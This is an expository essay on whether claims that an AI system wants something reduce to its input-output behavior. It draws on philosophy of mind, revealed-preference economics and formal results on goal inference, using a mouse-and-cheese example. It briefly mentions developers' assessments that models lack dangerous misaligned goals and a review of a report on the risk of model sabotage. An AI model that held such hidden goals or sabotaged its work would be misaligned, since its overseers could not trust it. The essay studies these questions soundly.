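# Whether claims about what an AI system wants reduce to its input-output behavior

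## What a goal claim says and what it would take to reduce it to behavior

A goal claim is a statement that a system wants or pursues something, for example that a mouse wants cheese, that a chess program wants to win, or that a language model wants to stay switched on. AI developers now make or deny such claims in official documents. Anthropic writes of its Claude Mythos Preview model, "We do not believe it has dangerous coherent goals." Philosophers have argued since at least the 1950s over whether such claims are ultimately about behavior. The question is more precise for neural networks, because a network computes a definite mathematical function. If "S wants X" is a claim about that function alone, then for any two systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs, it must be either true of both or false of both. Otherwise, its truth also depends on something else.

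### Functions, policies and a mouse

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. Training adjusts its weights, and once training stops, the weights determine an output, or a probability distribution over outputs, for every possible input. A language model, for instance, takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

When earlier inputs affect later outputs, the whole history has to count as the input. The philosopher Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) gives the example of a vending machine that sells a Coke for ten cents. A nickel produces nothing if it is the first coin, and a Coke if another nickel came just before. The machine's output therefore depends on the sequence of coins, not on the latest coin alone. A system's input-output function maps every possible input or input history to the system's output, including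 inputs the system will never receive.

For a system that acts, the usual name for this function is its policy: what the system does in each situation. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use about the smallest example there could be. A mouse stands in the middle of a grid. A block of cheese lies to its left or its right, with equal probability. The mouse sees which, takes one step left or right, and gets the cheese or misses it. With two inputs and two outputs, there are four policies that involve no chance:

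| Policy | Cheese on the left | Cheese on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Toward | step left | step right |
| Away | step right | step left |
| Always left | step left | step left |
| Always right | step right | step right |

A mouse that sometimes slips also has a policy, which consists of probabilities. For example, it might step toward the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side the cheese is on.

A reward function is a formal stand-in for a goal. It assigns a number to each pairing of a situation with an action. Write *s* for the side the cheese is on and *a* for the side the mouse steps to. The cheese-getting reward is then

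R(s, a) = +1 if a = s, and −1 otherwise.

Under this reward, Toward earns +1 on average, Away earns −1, the two constant policies earn 0, and the mouse that succeeds 80% of the time earns 0.6. The table of policies lists what the mouse does under each policy, but not the scores the reward function gives to what it might do. To infer a reward from a policy, we therefore have to assume something about how a mouse with that goal would act.

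### The reduction test

Many different programs can compute the same function. Suppose two mice both follow Toward. In the copying mouse, a signal from the left eye triggers a step to the left, a signal from the right eye triggers a step to the right, and nothing else is involved. The planning mouse uses a model of the grid to work out where each step would lead, scores both outcomes for cheese, and takes the better step. These mice are behavioral twins, meaning that they have the same input-output function but different internal workings, so watching how they move in response to cheese cannot tell them apart.

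Computer science has exact terms for the difference. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, number all the networks of a certain kind and write ψₘ for the function that network *m* computes. A property P is extensional when, for all *m* and *n*,

ψₘ = ψₙ implies that m has P if and only if n has P.

Robustness to small changes of input is extensional, because it is a property of the function a network computes and so is shared by all networks that compute that function. Running time is intensional, meaning that it belongs to the program, since a slow network and a fast one can compute the same function. *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) uses the term "extensional predicate" for a condition that, if it holds for one program, holds for every program that computes the same function.

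A goal claim reduces to behavior only if it is an extensional predicate, meaning that it has the same truth value for any two systems with the same input-output behavior. To show that a claim fails this test, it is enough to produce one pair of such systems where the claim is true of one and false of the other.

If we leave chance aside, the mouse has four possible policies, which form 2⁴ = 16 sets, so there are sixteen extensional predicates, including the two useless ones that hold of every mouse or of none. Someone who thinks "wants cheese" reduces to behavior has to pick one of the sixteen, most naturally the one that holds only of mice with the policy Toward. Someone who thinks the planning mouse wants cheese and the copying mouse does not can't pick any of them, because each one applies to both mice or to neither.

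All this assumes agreement on what counts as input and output, which can be defined in different ways. *Extensional Collapse Situations I* (2011) points out that whether a property is extensional depends on what one takes the meaning of the program to be. For example, the planning mouse may take longer to step off, and if running time counts as output, the two mice no longer have the same input-output behavior. Alex Byrne gives a harder case in his MIT OpenCourseWare handout *Behaviorism* (2011). His fingers would twitch if someone pushed a probe into the right region of his brain, and that is a behavioral disposition of a sort, but surely not one that a behaviorist means to include. Similarly, researchers can overwrite a neural network's internal activations in the middle of a computation and observe the output. Outputs produced this way do not belong to the input-output function. If they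 did, almost any fact about mechanism would count as behavior, and the test would exclude very little.

Passing the test shows only that a goal claim supervenes on input-output behavior. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, explains supervenience as a pattern in which there cannot be a difference in one respect without a difference in another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, everyone agrees that reduction requires supervenience, but whether supervenience is enough depends on what one expects of a reduction. It is not enough for someone who wants to write a goal claim down formally. When inputs can be arbitrarily long, there are infinitely many computable functions and uncountably many sets of them. Each set is an extensional predicate, but any language with a finite alphabet has only countably many formulas. Most extensional predicates therefore have no formula, even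 though the function determines the verdict in every case. This problem does not arise for the mouse, because its sixteen predicates can be listed.

A formula need not come with a way to check it. Dantsin and Wolpert prove a version of Rice's theorem, a classic result about computer programs, for recurrent networks, which process sequences of inputs. They show that if some of these networks have an extensional property (one that depends only on input-output behavior) and others lack it, no algorithm can always decide correctly from an arbitrary network's description whether it has the property. The theorem concerns idealized networks that may run forever, and Dantsin and Wolpert note that it leaves room for tests on restricted classes. With a finite list of possible inputs, one could in principle try them all. For a language model the list is too long to do this in practice, but that limit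 is separate from the theorem.

### Meaning, truth and evidence

People arguing about whether an AI "really wants" something tend to confuse three separate questions: what the words mean, what would make the claim true, and what evidence there is for it. The reduction test applies directly to only one of them.

The strongest behaviorist position about meaning is that talk about minds is just talk about behavior. On this view, Janet's desire for ice cream amounts to a tendency to look for it, other things being equal, to use an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviourism, analytic* (1998). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stipulate a similar meaning in *Resources for Chapter 3*, an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By "wants" they mean that the AI will behave as though it wants things, reliably steering the world toward certain outcomes, whether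 or not it has anything like human feelings. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a response to their book on the Computational Complexity blog, discusses whether we should reason about AI as though it has agency and preferences at all. Two people could agree about everything a system does and contains and still disagree about whether "it wants X", because one takes "wants" to imply a feeling and the other takes it to mean steering toward an outcome.

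Even a stipulation leaves some questions open. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether wanting cheese tomorrow is still wanting cheese, and whether a mouse that wants cheese with olives, but never cheese on its own, wants cheese. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure and that a score only measures how well a formal model fits a system. Even if that conclusion is too strong, somebody has to choose among the mouse's sixteen predicates, because the word "wants" does not determine the choice by itself.

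Whether a goal claim reduces to behavior depends on what makes the claim true. Byrne distinguishes two kinds of behaviorism. Analytical behaviorism holds that statements about minds can be translated into statements about physical behavior. Supervenient behaviorism holds that two creatures that differ mentally must also differ in their behavioral dispositions. The first view entails the second, but not the reverse. So a philosopher can give up every proposed definition of wanting and still hold that creatures with the same behavioral dispositions always want the same things.

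Evidence is the easiest of the three to mistake for something else. Byrne imagines Newcomers, humanoid visitors who behave just as we do but whose insides are nothing like ours. Almost anyone would grant that their behavior is excellent evidence that they have minds. The behaviorist makes a much stronger claim: that anything that behaves that way is guaranteed to have a mind.

The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed when an evolved internal program guides it. The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected that nobody can observe the program, so our judgments about goals must have some other basis, and he looked for a purely behavioral definition. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) argues that Nagel conflated what makes something goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. Mayr could accept that people judge an animal's goals by watching it and still hold that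 the program is what makes its behavior goal-directed.

Conversely, a claim purely about the function can rest on evidence from inside the network. Nobody can run a language model on every possible prompt, so a researcher who cares only about outputs may still study the internals to predict the outputs on untried prompts. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. One claim METR lists in the review is that models trained under Anthropic's current practices are relatively unlikely to have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals". Anthropic's assessment of the model drew on simulated scenarios, monitoring of its use, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. This mix of evidence doesn't show whether the claim about goals concerns the function or the program.

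### Three readings of "wants"

On the behaviorist reading, to want something is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. Block's formulation is the most useful here because it is nearly formal. He says behaviorism equates desiring G with satisfying a particular, possibly infinite, set of conditionals of the form "It will emit O given I". Such a set partly or completely describes an input-output function, so this form of behaviorism passes the reduction test by construction, but a behaviorist still has to specify which conditionals belong in the set.

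Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On this view, whether a system has a goal depends on how useful attributing that goal is for predicting the system. If outputs are all there is to predict, two systems with the same input-output behavior also have the same goals. Unlike in behaviorism, a goal is attributed according to how well it accounts for the behavior as a whole, without a fixed list of responses for each desire.

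On the internalist reading, wanting G depends on having internal states or processes of a certain kind, whatever the behavior. Functionalism is the best-known form of this reading, and Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, contrasts it directly with the behaviorist formula. For a functionalist, a system might have all the right input-output relations and still not desire G, because desiring G also requires internal states with the right causal relations to one another and to the inputs and outputs. Block adds that functionalists treat mental states as real causes of behavior, whereas behaviorists such as Gilbert Ryle did not. For Ryle, someone who calls a glass brittle is saying only that it breaks easily, and someone who ascribes a mental state is likewise saying only what a person would do. Block's criterion for behaviorism matches the reduction test, since he holds that an account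 of pain is hardly behaviorist if it allows a system to behave in all possible circumstances exactly as if it were in pain without being in pain.

Functionalist definitions can look behaviorist, which can mislead anyone trying to formalize a goal claim. The standard technique, named after Frank Ramsey, replaces every mental term with a variable and keeps only the words for inputs and outputs. For the mouse, the result might read, "There are two internal states, one caused by the sight of cheese and one present whatever the mouse sees; together they cause a step toward the cheese; and the mouse is in the second." But "there are two internal states" is a condition on the program. A mouse whose eyes drove its legs without such a pair of states in between would fail this condition even if it made all the same moves. A formula can therefore mention only inputs, outputs and logic without being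 extensional.

Recent internalist work is about actual networks. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, define goals as internal states that a system commits to before acting, can realize by different means, and maintains while it acts. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, they found 122 attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) whose outputs carry the next step of a programming task. When they transplanted these outputs from a Python context into a C++ one, the outputs triggered the same operation in the different code up to 96% of the time. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) likewise treats goals as representations that control behavior through a principle of rationality and combine with other goals and knowledge of the world. By either standard, a network with identical outputs but no such internal state would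 lack the goal.

A failed reduction test would not by itself prove the internalists right, because wants could also depend on history. Bennett illustrates this kind of dependence with a dollar bill. The shapes on the paper depend only on where the ink is, but being a dollar depends on who printed it and where, so even a perfect copy can be counterfeit. Similarly, if wanting cheese required a certain history, such as having been fed cheese or trained with it, two mice could match in behavior and mechanism and still differ in what they want.

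### What a proof would be about

Suppose someone has to prove that a particular network does not want X. If the claim is about the function the network computes, they must prove a statement about its outputs across all possible input histories. The proof may use the weights, but its conclusion also holds for any other network that computes the same function, such as a version rewritten to run faster on new hardware. If the claim is about the program, an engineer who swaps in an exact behavioral twin needs a new proof, and even a complete record of every output would not settle the question. For the mouse, that record takes two trials, one with the cheese on each side, provided the mouse's policy involves no chance. An observer would then know the whole function but still could not tell whether the mouse is copying or planning.

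## First attempt: defining a want by what the system would do

The simplest way to turn a goal claim into a claim about behavior is to say that S wants X if S would act so as to bring about X. For the mouse in the grid, this definition picks out the policy Toward. It passes the reduction test because it mentions only what the mouse does, but it does not specify which circumstances "would" covers.

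Philosophers of science ran into this problem in the mid-twentieth century. As Tugby (2024) recounts in *The property of goal-directedness*, writers such as Arturo Rosenblueth, Richard Braithwaite and Nagel hoped to ground goals in patterns of behavior. They counted a system as goal-directed if it reached an outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and made up for disturbances along the way, as a falcon does when it changes course to follow its prey. But many systems pursue goals they never reach. In Israel Scheffler's example, a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out. Nothing the cat actually does shows that it is after a mouse rather than a bird.

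A natural revision is to ask what the cat would do if a mouse appeared, but Tugby gives counterexamples to that too. If the owner would hand the cat some salmon as soon as a mouse appeared, and the cat would then forget the mouse, it is false that the cat would catch the mouse, even though it was waiting for one. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, though it was not waiting for cream. One can add "provided nothing gets in the way", but a full list of obstacles would never end. If an obstacle is instead defined as anything that prevents the outcome, the definition says only that the outcome would occur unless something prevented it. Tugby concludes only that the known definitions of this kind either have counterexamples or become trivial, not that no such definition can work.

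A complete input-output function removes part of the difficulty. It specifies how the cat would respond to a mouse alone, to a mouse with salmon and to cream, so each conditional about these cases is either true or false. We still have to decide which conditionals make up the want, and it is hard to state a rule for choosing them without using the word "goal" again.

### Logical behaviorism

Carl Hempel, a logical behaviorist, argued in the 1930s that a meaningful psychological statement is shorthand for the physical tests that would verify it. "Paul has a toothache" would mean that Paul weeps and makes certain gestures, says "I have a toothache" when someone asks what is wrong, and has a decayed tooth. Hempel's list also included blood pressure and processes in the nervous system. Even a perfect translation of this kind would not reduce the statement to input-output behavior, because it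 mentions what is going on inside Paul.

Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), stayed closer to behavior. Although he compared dispositions to the brittleness of glass, he held that a mental disposition can show itself in indefinitely many ways. A mouse that wants cheese may run to it, sniff at a cupboard or wait by a plate. This answers the cat and salmon cases, since no single response has to occur. But without a fixed list of responses, something else has to make them all signs of the same want. The obvious candidate is that they are all sensible things to do for someone who wants cheese, and what is sensible depends on what one believes.

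A person can also be disposed to bring something about without wanting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player who tends to double-fault because she expects to, even though she does not want to. Other philosophers hold that judging an act to be good or obligatory can lead someone to do it without any prior desire. If they are right, a person can behave as though she wanted to do something when she only thinks she ought to.

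### Revealed preference

Economists came to a similar view because they wanted a theory of consumers that did not depend on unobservable satisfaction. In 1938, Paul Samuelson proposed starting from choices. If someone buys x when she could have had y, her choice reveals a preference for x over y. A consistency condition, now known as the weak axiom, rules out her choosing y another time when x is also available. On the strict reading of revealed preference theory, preferences are just such patterns of choice. A mouse that follows Toward always takes the side with cheese over the side without it, so on this reading it prefers cheese to no cheese.

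Amartya Sen objected in 1977 that economists used "preference" for both what a person chooses and what makes her better off. If a preference is both by definition, anyone who chooses consistently counts as pursuing her own advantage, even when she acts from duty at her own expense. Sen later gave an example that also challenges the consistency condition. A polite guest takes an apple from a bowl that holds two, but takes nothing when only one is left. Her choices seem to reveal that she prefers an apple to nothing and nothing to an apple. The contradiction goes away if we describe the second option as "taking the last apple", but to know that this description is right, we need to know what she cares about.

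Daniel Hausman's main objection is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. A shopper who prefers x may buy y because she wrongly thinks x has sold out, so her choice reveals her preference only to someone who knows what she thought was available. Hausman also points out that people have preferences among outcomes they can never choose between. In a game where one player moves first and the other then settles the result, the first player has to rank results that only the second can choose. If preferences were patterns in choices, the first player would have no such ranking, and game theory could not analyze the game.

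Revealed preference still has defenders. Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) replies that arguments like Hausman's establish only a "limited mentalism", on which economists must consider an agent's mental states when describing the options she is choosing between, but can still treat preference itself as behavioral. Vredenburgh (2020, *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*) answers a different objection, that preferences cannot explain choices if they are just patterns of choice. She rejects the view of explanation behind this objection and argues for one based on unification. By contrast, Dietrich and List (2012, *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*) argue that preferences and beliefs are real but not directly observable, like electrons.

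Thoma's defense may well be enough for economics, where the setting often makes clear what people think they are choosing between. But it does not make a goal claim extensional. Two mice that make the same movements can have different preferences if they see their options differently, and the input-output function does not specify how a mouse sees its options.

### The mouse that sees a trap

A mouse with the policy Away always steps to the side without cheese, so by the plain definition it does not want cheese. But if it believes the cheese is bait in a trap, it may want cheese very much and want even more not to be caught. Another mouse steps away because it dislikes cheese. The two mice have the same input-output function, but only the first wants cheese.

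A little arithmetic shows how much the policy leaves open. Let *c* be the value the mouse puts on eating the cheese, −*t* the value it puts on being caught, and *p* the probability it gives to the cheese being bait. Stepping away is worth 0. If the mouse maximizes expected value, it steps toward the cheese when

(1 − p)c − pt > 0.

For a mouse with c = 1, t = 9 and p = 0.5, this expression equals −4, so the mouse steps away. A mouse that dislikes cheese and sees no trap, with c = −1, t = 9 and p = 0, gets −1 and also steps away. Toward is ambiguous too, because a mouse that dislikes cheese but would like to be caught, with c = −1, t = −9 and p = 0.5, gets +4 and steps toward the cheese. An observer can infer from the policy only the sign of an expression with three unknowns.

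The obvious repair is to add belief to the definition, so that S wants X if S would do whatever it believed would bring X about. A behaviorist then has to define belief too. Braithwaite suggested that to believe a proposition is, roughly, to act in a way that will tend to satisfy one's "springs of action" if the proposition is true. But springs of action are wants, or something very like them, so each definition depends on the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this problem as "The Intentional Circle".

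Peter Geach and Roderick Chisholm published versions of this objection in 1957. Geach, writing against Ryle, pointed out that what a man does when he expects rain depends on whether he minds getting wet. Chisholm, in *Perceiving*, picked expectation as the mental state most likely to have a purely physical definition and tried to write one. On this definition, Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railroad station within twenty-five minutes if he is in a bodily state that meeting her there in that time would fulfill or failing to do so would disrupt.

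Each repair to the definition brings back a mental term, such as belief, perception or desire. Jones might meet his aunt but take her for someone else, in which case nothing is fulfilled, so the definition has to say that he perceives her as his aunt. He might meet her at the railroad station while believing that he is at the bus terminal, and be surprised to see her, so the definition also needs a clause about where he believes he is. If he doesn't much care about his aunt, missing her may not disrupt anything, so he has to be looking for her. Even then, a stronger desire may distract him. Chisholm notes that Braithwaite's definition has the same problem. Someone may want to survive a trip over Niagara Falls, believe correctly that the water at the bottom is deep, and still act in a way that does not satisfy the wish.

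Chisholm left open the possibility of defining some simple expectations in infants and animals without mental terms. Perhaps a mouse that just runs at cheese is such a case. The mouse that fears a trap is a harder case, because what it does depends on what it takes the cheese to be.

The objection shows that we cannot define wants before beliefs, or beliefs before wants, but it doesn't rule out defining them together: a system has a certain belief and a certain want if the pair accounts for its whole policy. This definition would mention only the input-output function, so it would pass the reduction test. It would also use far more evidence than one step in a grid. We could show the mouse cheese on a plate, cheese on a spring and a spring without cheese. Each new display gives another inequality to fit, but what the mouse takes the display to be may be another unknown. Whether the whole policy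 would rule out all but one pair is a mathematical question.

### Every deterministic policy is optimal for something

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, set up this question so that belief and goal can vary together. They assume an observer knows a system's whole policy, which they represent as a transducer that gives a probability for each possible next output. After an output and an input, it becomes another transducer, which describes how the system will behave from then on. The transducer does not describe internal states.

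A second transducer, the teleo-environment, represents the system's beliefs and goals. It takes the system's actions as inputs and returns sensor values, along with a signal at each step, hidden from the system, that marks success or no success. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of succeeding at least once. If the system's policy π is optimal for teleo-environment ε, an observer can consistently treat the system as believing that it lives in ε and as pursuing whatever counts as success there. This does not depend on the system's real environment. For the mouse that walks away, one suitable ε has traps under the cheese, and another has harmless cheese but counts avoiding it as success.

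*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. We therefore can't recognize agents by whether their policies are optimal in this sense, because every deterministic policy is.

For any deterministic policy π, the proof builds a "testing environment" that produces sensor values at random, with equal probabilities. As long as the system does what π would do, each step has a 3/4 chance of success. After the first deviation, the system enters the "doom" environment, where success never occurs. A system that follows π has a probability of (1/4)ⁿ of going n steps without success. This shrinks to zero as n grows, so the system eventually succeeds with probability 1. Any other policy deviates from π in some situation. Because the sensor values are random, that situation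 has some chance of coming up before the first success, and then the system never succeeds. So every other policy has a success probability below 1.

In the testing environment for Always left, a mouse that always steps left is certain to succeed, while one that always steps right succeeds with probability 3/4, because the first chance of success comes before its wrong step has any effect. So we can describe the Always left mouse as pursuing a goal perfectly rationally while believing that a single step to the right would ruin everything. The same goes for the other three deterministic policies.

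By contrast, a policy that involves chance, such as that of the mouse that steps toward the cheese 80% of the time, is never uniquely optimal. It is a mixture of other policies, and its success probability is the weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them does just as well. It is still optimal for some environments, if only because every policy is optimal where success is impossible.

This changes if the comparison includes only systems with certain limits. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver who must turn at the second exit of a motorway but cannot remember passing the first. A driver who continues with probability q at every exit succeeds with probability q(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1/2, so flipping a coin at each exit is the only optimal policy for a driver without memory. A driver with memory would pass one exit and take the next. Whether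 coin-flipping looks like the best way to pursue a goal therefore depends on what we assume about the driver's memory.

Beliefs and goals are also hard to separate as the system learns. McGregor and colleagues describe a system for which only the first success counts. Its first step leads either to success and environment X, or to no success and environment Y, and it can't tell which environment it is in. Action A would bring another success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. Even if the system ends up in X 90% of the time, it should do B, because A could add nothing. An observer who didn't know that only the first success counts would conclude from this choice that the system thinks it is in Y, when X is nine times as likely.

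Some older theorems do derive utilities from something observable, or nearly so. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and later Leonard Savage, proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be represented as maximizing expected utility. In these theorems the possible representations differ only by fairly simple transformations. But the theorems start from a ranking of prospects, whereas an observer of the mouse starts from its movements. McGregor and colleagues do not assume such a ranking, and they give Hausman's reason, which is that we cannot infer an agent's preferences from its choices without knowing its beliefs, and we cannot infer its beliefs without knowing what it values. Without the ranking, very different kinds of teleo-environment can fit the same policy.

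The testing environment is a poor explanation of any system's behavior, because it amounts to saying that the system thinks it must do exactly what it does. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that explaining a real agent this way will rarely if ever be fruitful. They also admit that their framework offers no way to say which attributions are better or more natural, so it leaves out Dennett's point that the intentional stance is more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect the answer lies in bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited resources.

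The theorem therefore rules out defining goals and beliefs together by accepting any pair that makes the policy optimal. It does not rule out a definition that ranks the pairs. If the ranking used only the policy and the simplicity of each pair, the resulting goal claim would still be extensional. But optimality alone doesn't provide a ranking, so someone would have to justify the one they used.

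An observer could also look inside the system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assign each internal state of a machine a probability distribution that represents beliefs. These beliefs must follow Bayes' theorem as inputs arrive, and the machine's outputs must be optimal given its beliefs and goal. The beliefs need not be true of the machine's surroundings. These requirements are stricter than fitting the outputs, but McGregor and colleagues note that there is usually more than one reasonable way to treat a system as an agent, including in work of this kind.

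### Getting a world model from a policy and its goals

So far the observer has had to guess both the mouse's beliefs and its wants. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an observer can learn when the goals are known. The agent in the paper is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal as part of its input and chooses actions accordingly. The goals are sequences of conditions, such as "reach this state, then take that action", or choices between such sequences. A goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence. The agent must be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability.

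From such a policy, Richens and colleagues recover a world model, meaning an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. For a true probability P and a depth n greater than 1, the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is 0.3 and the agent is perfect up to depth 101, the estimate is off by at most about 0.065. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the bound rises to about 0.092. The bound shrinks as the depth n grows, so even a fairly unreliable agent reveals an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

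The method is to offer the agent bets. Imagine a mouse that follows instructions and lives with a lever that releases cheese 30% of the time. We tell it to either step left and then get cheese at most k times in the next ten presses, or step right and then get cheese more than k times. A competent mouse picks the option that is more likely to succeed. At k = 2, "at most two" has a probability of about 0.38, so it steps right. At k = 3, "at most three" has a probability of about 0.65, so it steps left. From its choices alone, we can infer that the lever works about three times in ten. Using more presses makes the estimate more precise.

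Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in random environments with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on randomly generated experience, and more training let the agents handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing for them. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents mastered deeper goals.

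In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its first action reveals nothing that narrows down the transition probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. The mouse in the grid, which takes only one step, is much closer to this case than to the lever mouse.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below 1/2. At 1/2, an agent could answer every bet by flipping a coin, and its answers would contain no information. Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for a deterministic agent. For the lever, we can ask the mouse to choose between one release and a run of failures. It will bet on three failures in a row (probability 0.343) over one release (0.3), but on one release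 over four failures in a row (0.240). Those two answers place the probability of a release between about 0.28 and 0.32.

The same paper covers agents that cannot fully observe their environment. Even if every state looks the same to the agent, an observer can recover the true transition probabilities from its policy, a result Cifuentes calls somewhat counterintuitive. This works because the goals still refer to the real states, and after the first step the agent can do no better than move at random. All its knowledge of the world shows up in which bet it takes. The method would fail if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, because an agent that sees the same thing everywhere could then be optimal without knowing anything about the transitions. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking longer might also make the result false.

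The world model the observer extracts depends only on the system's input-output function, so two systems that behave identically yield the same model, even if one of them plans with it and the other has no separate part that represents the lever. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or knows its contents.

### Why the policy alone supplies neither

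Richens and colleagues compare their result with two familiar procedures. Planning uses a world model and a goal to work out what to do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behavior and a world model. Richens and colleagues' method infers a world model from an agent's behavior and its goals.

| Procedure | What one starts with | What one gets |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | world model and goal | policy |
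| Inverse reinforcement learning | policy and world model | goal |
| World-model extraction | policy and goal | world model |

Each procedure needs two of the three. With only the policy, an observer can change the goal and then change the model to compensate. The mouse that follows Toward may want cheese and believe that a step to the left takes it left. Or it may want to avoid cheese and believe that the floor is rigged, so that a step to the left takes it right. Either way, it steps toward the cheese every time. We could rule out the second explanation if we knew either that the mouse understands the floor or that it wants cheese, but we can't learn either from the two moves in the policy.

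The lever mouse has a richer policy, since it answers many different questions, but its answers reveal the lever's probability only because we know what the instructions mean. Suppose we had the meaning backwards, and the word we read as "release" meant "stay shut" to the mouse. The same answers would then come from a competent mouse in a world where the lever stays shut 30% of the time and releases cheese 70%. Every input and output would be the same, but we would attribute different goals to the mouse and different beliefs about the lever.

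Richens and colleagues also consider an agent that is competent by the standards of its own world model, whether or not that model is true. Their method then recovers the agent's model, which is close to what we ordinarily call its beliefs. That would tell us whether a mouse sees a trap, but only if we assume that the mouse has a model, that it acts consistently with that model, and that we know its goals. In both readings of the lever mouse's answers, we also assumed that the mouse was rational enough to bet on the likelier outcome.

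## Why the same behavior fits every reward when rationality is left open

Suppose an observer knows a mouse's whole policy and what the mouse believes about cheese, traps and levers. The observer still can't tell what the mouse wants without knowing how good it is at getting what it wants. A mouse that leaves cheese behind may not care for cheese, or it may want cheese but be bad at getting it.

Unlike McGregor and colleagues, who kept the system rational and let its beliefs vary, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat the world as known and let the system's rationality vary. They prove that without assumptions about how a system gets from its goal to its actions, its policy is compatible with every possible reward function. They were considering an AI trying to infer people's goals by watching them, but the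 proof applies to any system with a policy.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already described this difficulty in 2015 as "the easy goal inference problem". The problem is to find any reasonable approximation of what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considered this wide open, and still very hard for a person making simple decisions in a toy world. A perfect model of someone's behavior lets an AI imitate that person, including their mistakes. To do better by the person's own standards, the AI needs to know which parts of the behavior are mistakes, and the table doesn't contain that information.

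### One policy, any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a world by its possible states, the available actions, a starting state, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. Reward functions R take values from −1 to 1, and policies π are deterministic. Since a state can include everything that has happened so far, the setup also covers systems with memory.

A planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It contains all of the system's rationality and all of its biases. One planner might return the best policy for whatever reward function it receives, another might look only one step ahead, and a third might do well except when it is tired. A decomposition of π is a pair (p, R) such that

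p(R) = π.

The observer knows π and the world perfectly, so watching the system longer would add nothing. The observer's task is to find the right decomposition of π.

Theorem 1 has two parts. First, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Second, if a planner p returns π for at least one reward function, then there is an R with p(R) = π, which is true by definition. So a policy rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only the planners that never return it.

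Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. It is reasonable to exclude a planner that ignores its reward function, since it arguably isn't planning, but this is an assumption about planners that no observation of the policy supports. Excluding it also doesn't help much, because planners that do respond to their reward functions cause the same problem.

### The mouse and the curtain

A mouse finds cheese in one of three equally likely places: in the open on the left, in the open on the right, or behind a curtain. It can take the cheese or leave it. The mouse takes the cheese when it finds it in the open, on either side, and leaves it when it finds it behind the curtain.

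For a mouse that likes cheese, let getting cheese be worth +1 and going without be worth −1. There are at least three ways to account for what it does:

| Account | Worth of taking cheese in the open | Worth of taking cheese behind the curtain | Average reward earned | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cheese, errs at curtains | +1 | +1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Likes cheese except behind curtains | +1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
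| Hates cheese and plans backwards | −1 | −1 | −1/3 | 4/3 |

In each row, leaving the cheese is worth the opposite of taking it, so the best possible average is 1. Regret is that best average minus the mouse's own average. In the first account the mouse earns +1 twice and −1 once, for an average of 1/3 and a regret of 2/3. In the second it gets what it wants every time, so its regret is 0. In the third it gets what it hates in the two open places and avoids it only at the curtain, for an average of −1/3 and a regret of 4/3.

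The planners also differ. The first picks the better action in the open and the worse one at the curtain. The second always picks the better action. The third picks the worse action in the open and the better one at the curtain. All three pairs predict the same moves in all three places, so we can't tell from the mouse's policy which pair is right. Observing a system in more environments removes some other ambiguities about its reward, but not necessarily this one.

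For any deterministic policy, some reward function brings the regret down to zero, so an observer who always chose the account with the lowest regret would never find a mouse making a mistake. The choice of account also affects how to help the mouse. A helper should pull back the curtain if the first account is right, leave the mouse alone if the second is right, and take the cheese away if the third is right.

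### Decompositions built from the policy alone

One can write down a decomposition without knowing what the system wants. Armstrong and Mindermann give three such planner-reward pairs, which they call degenerate. They write −p for the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R).

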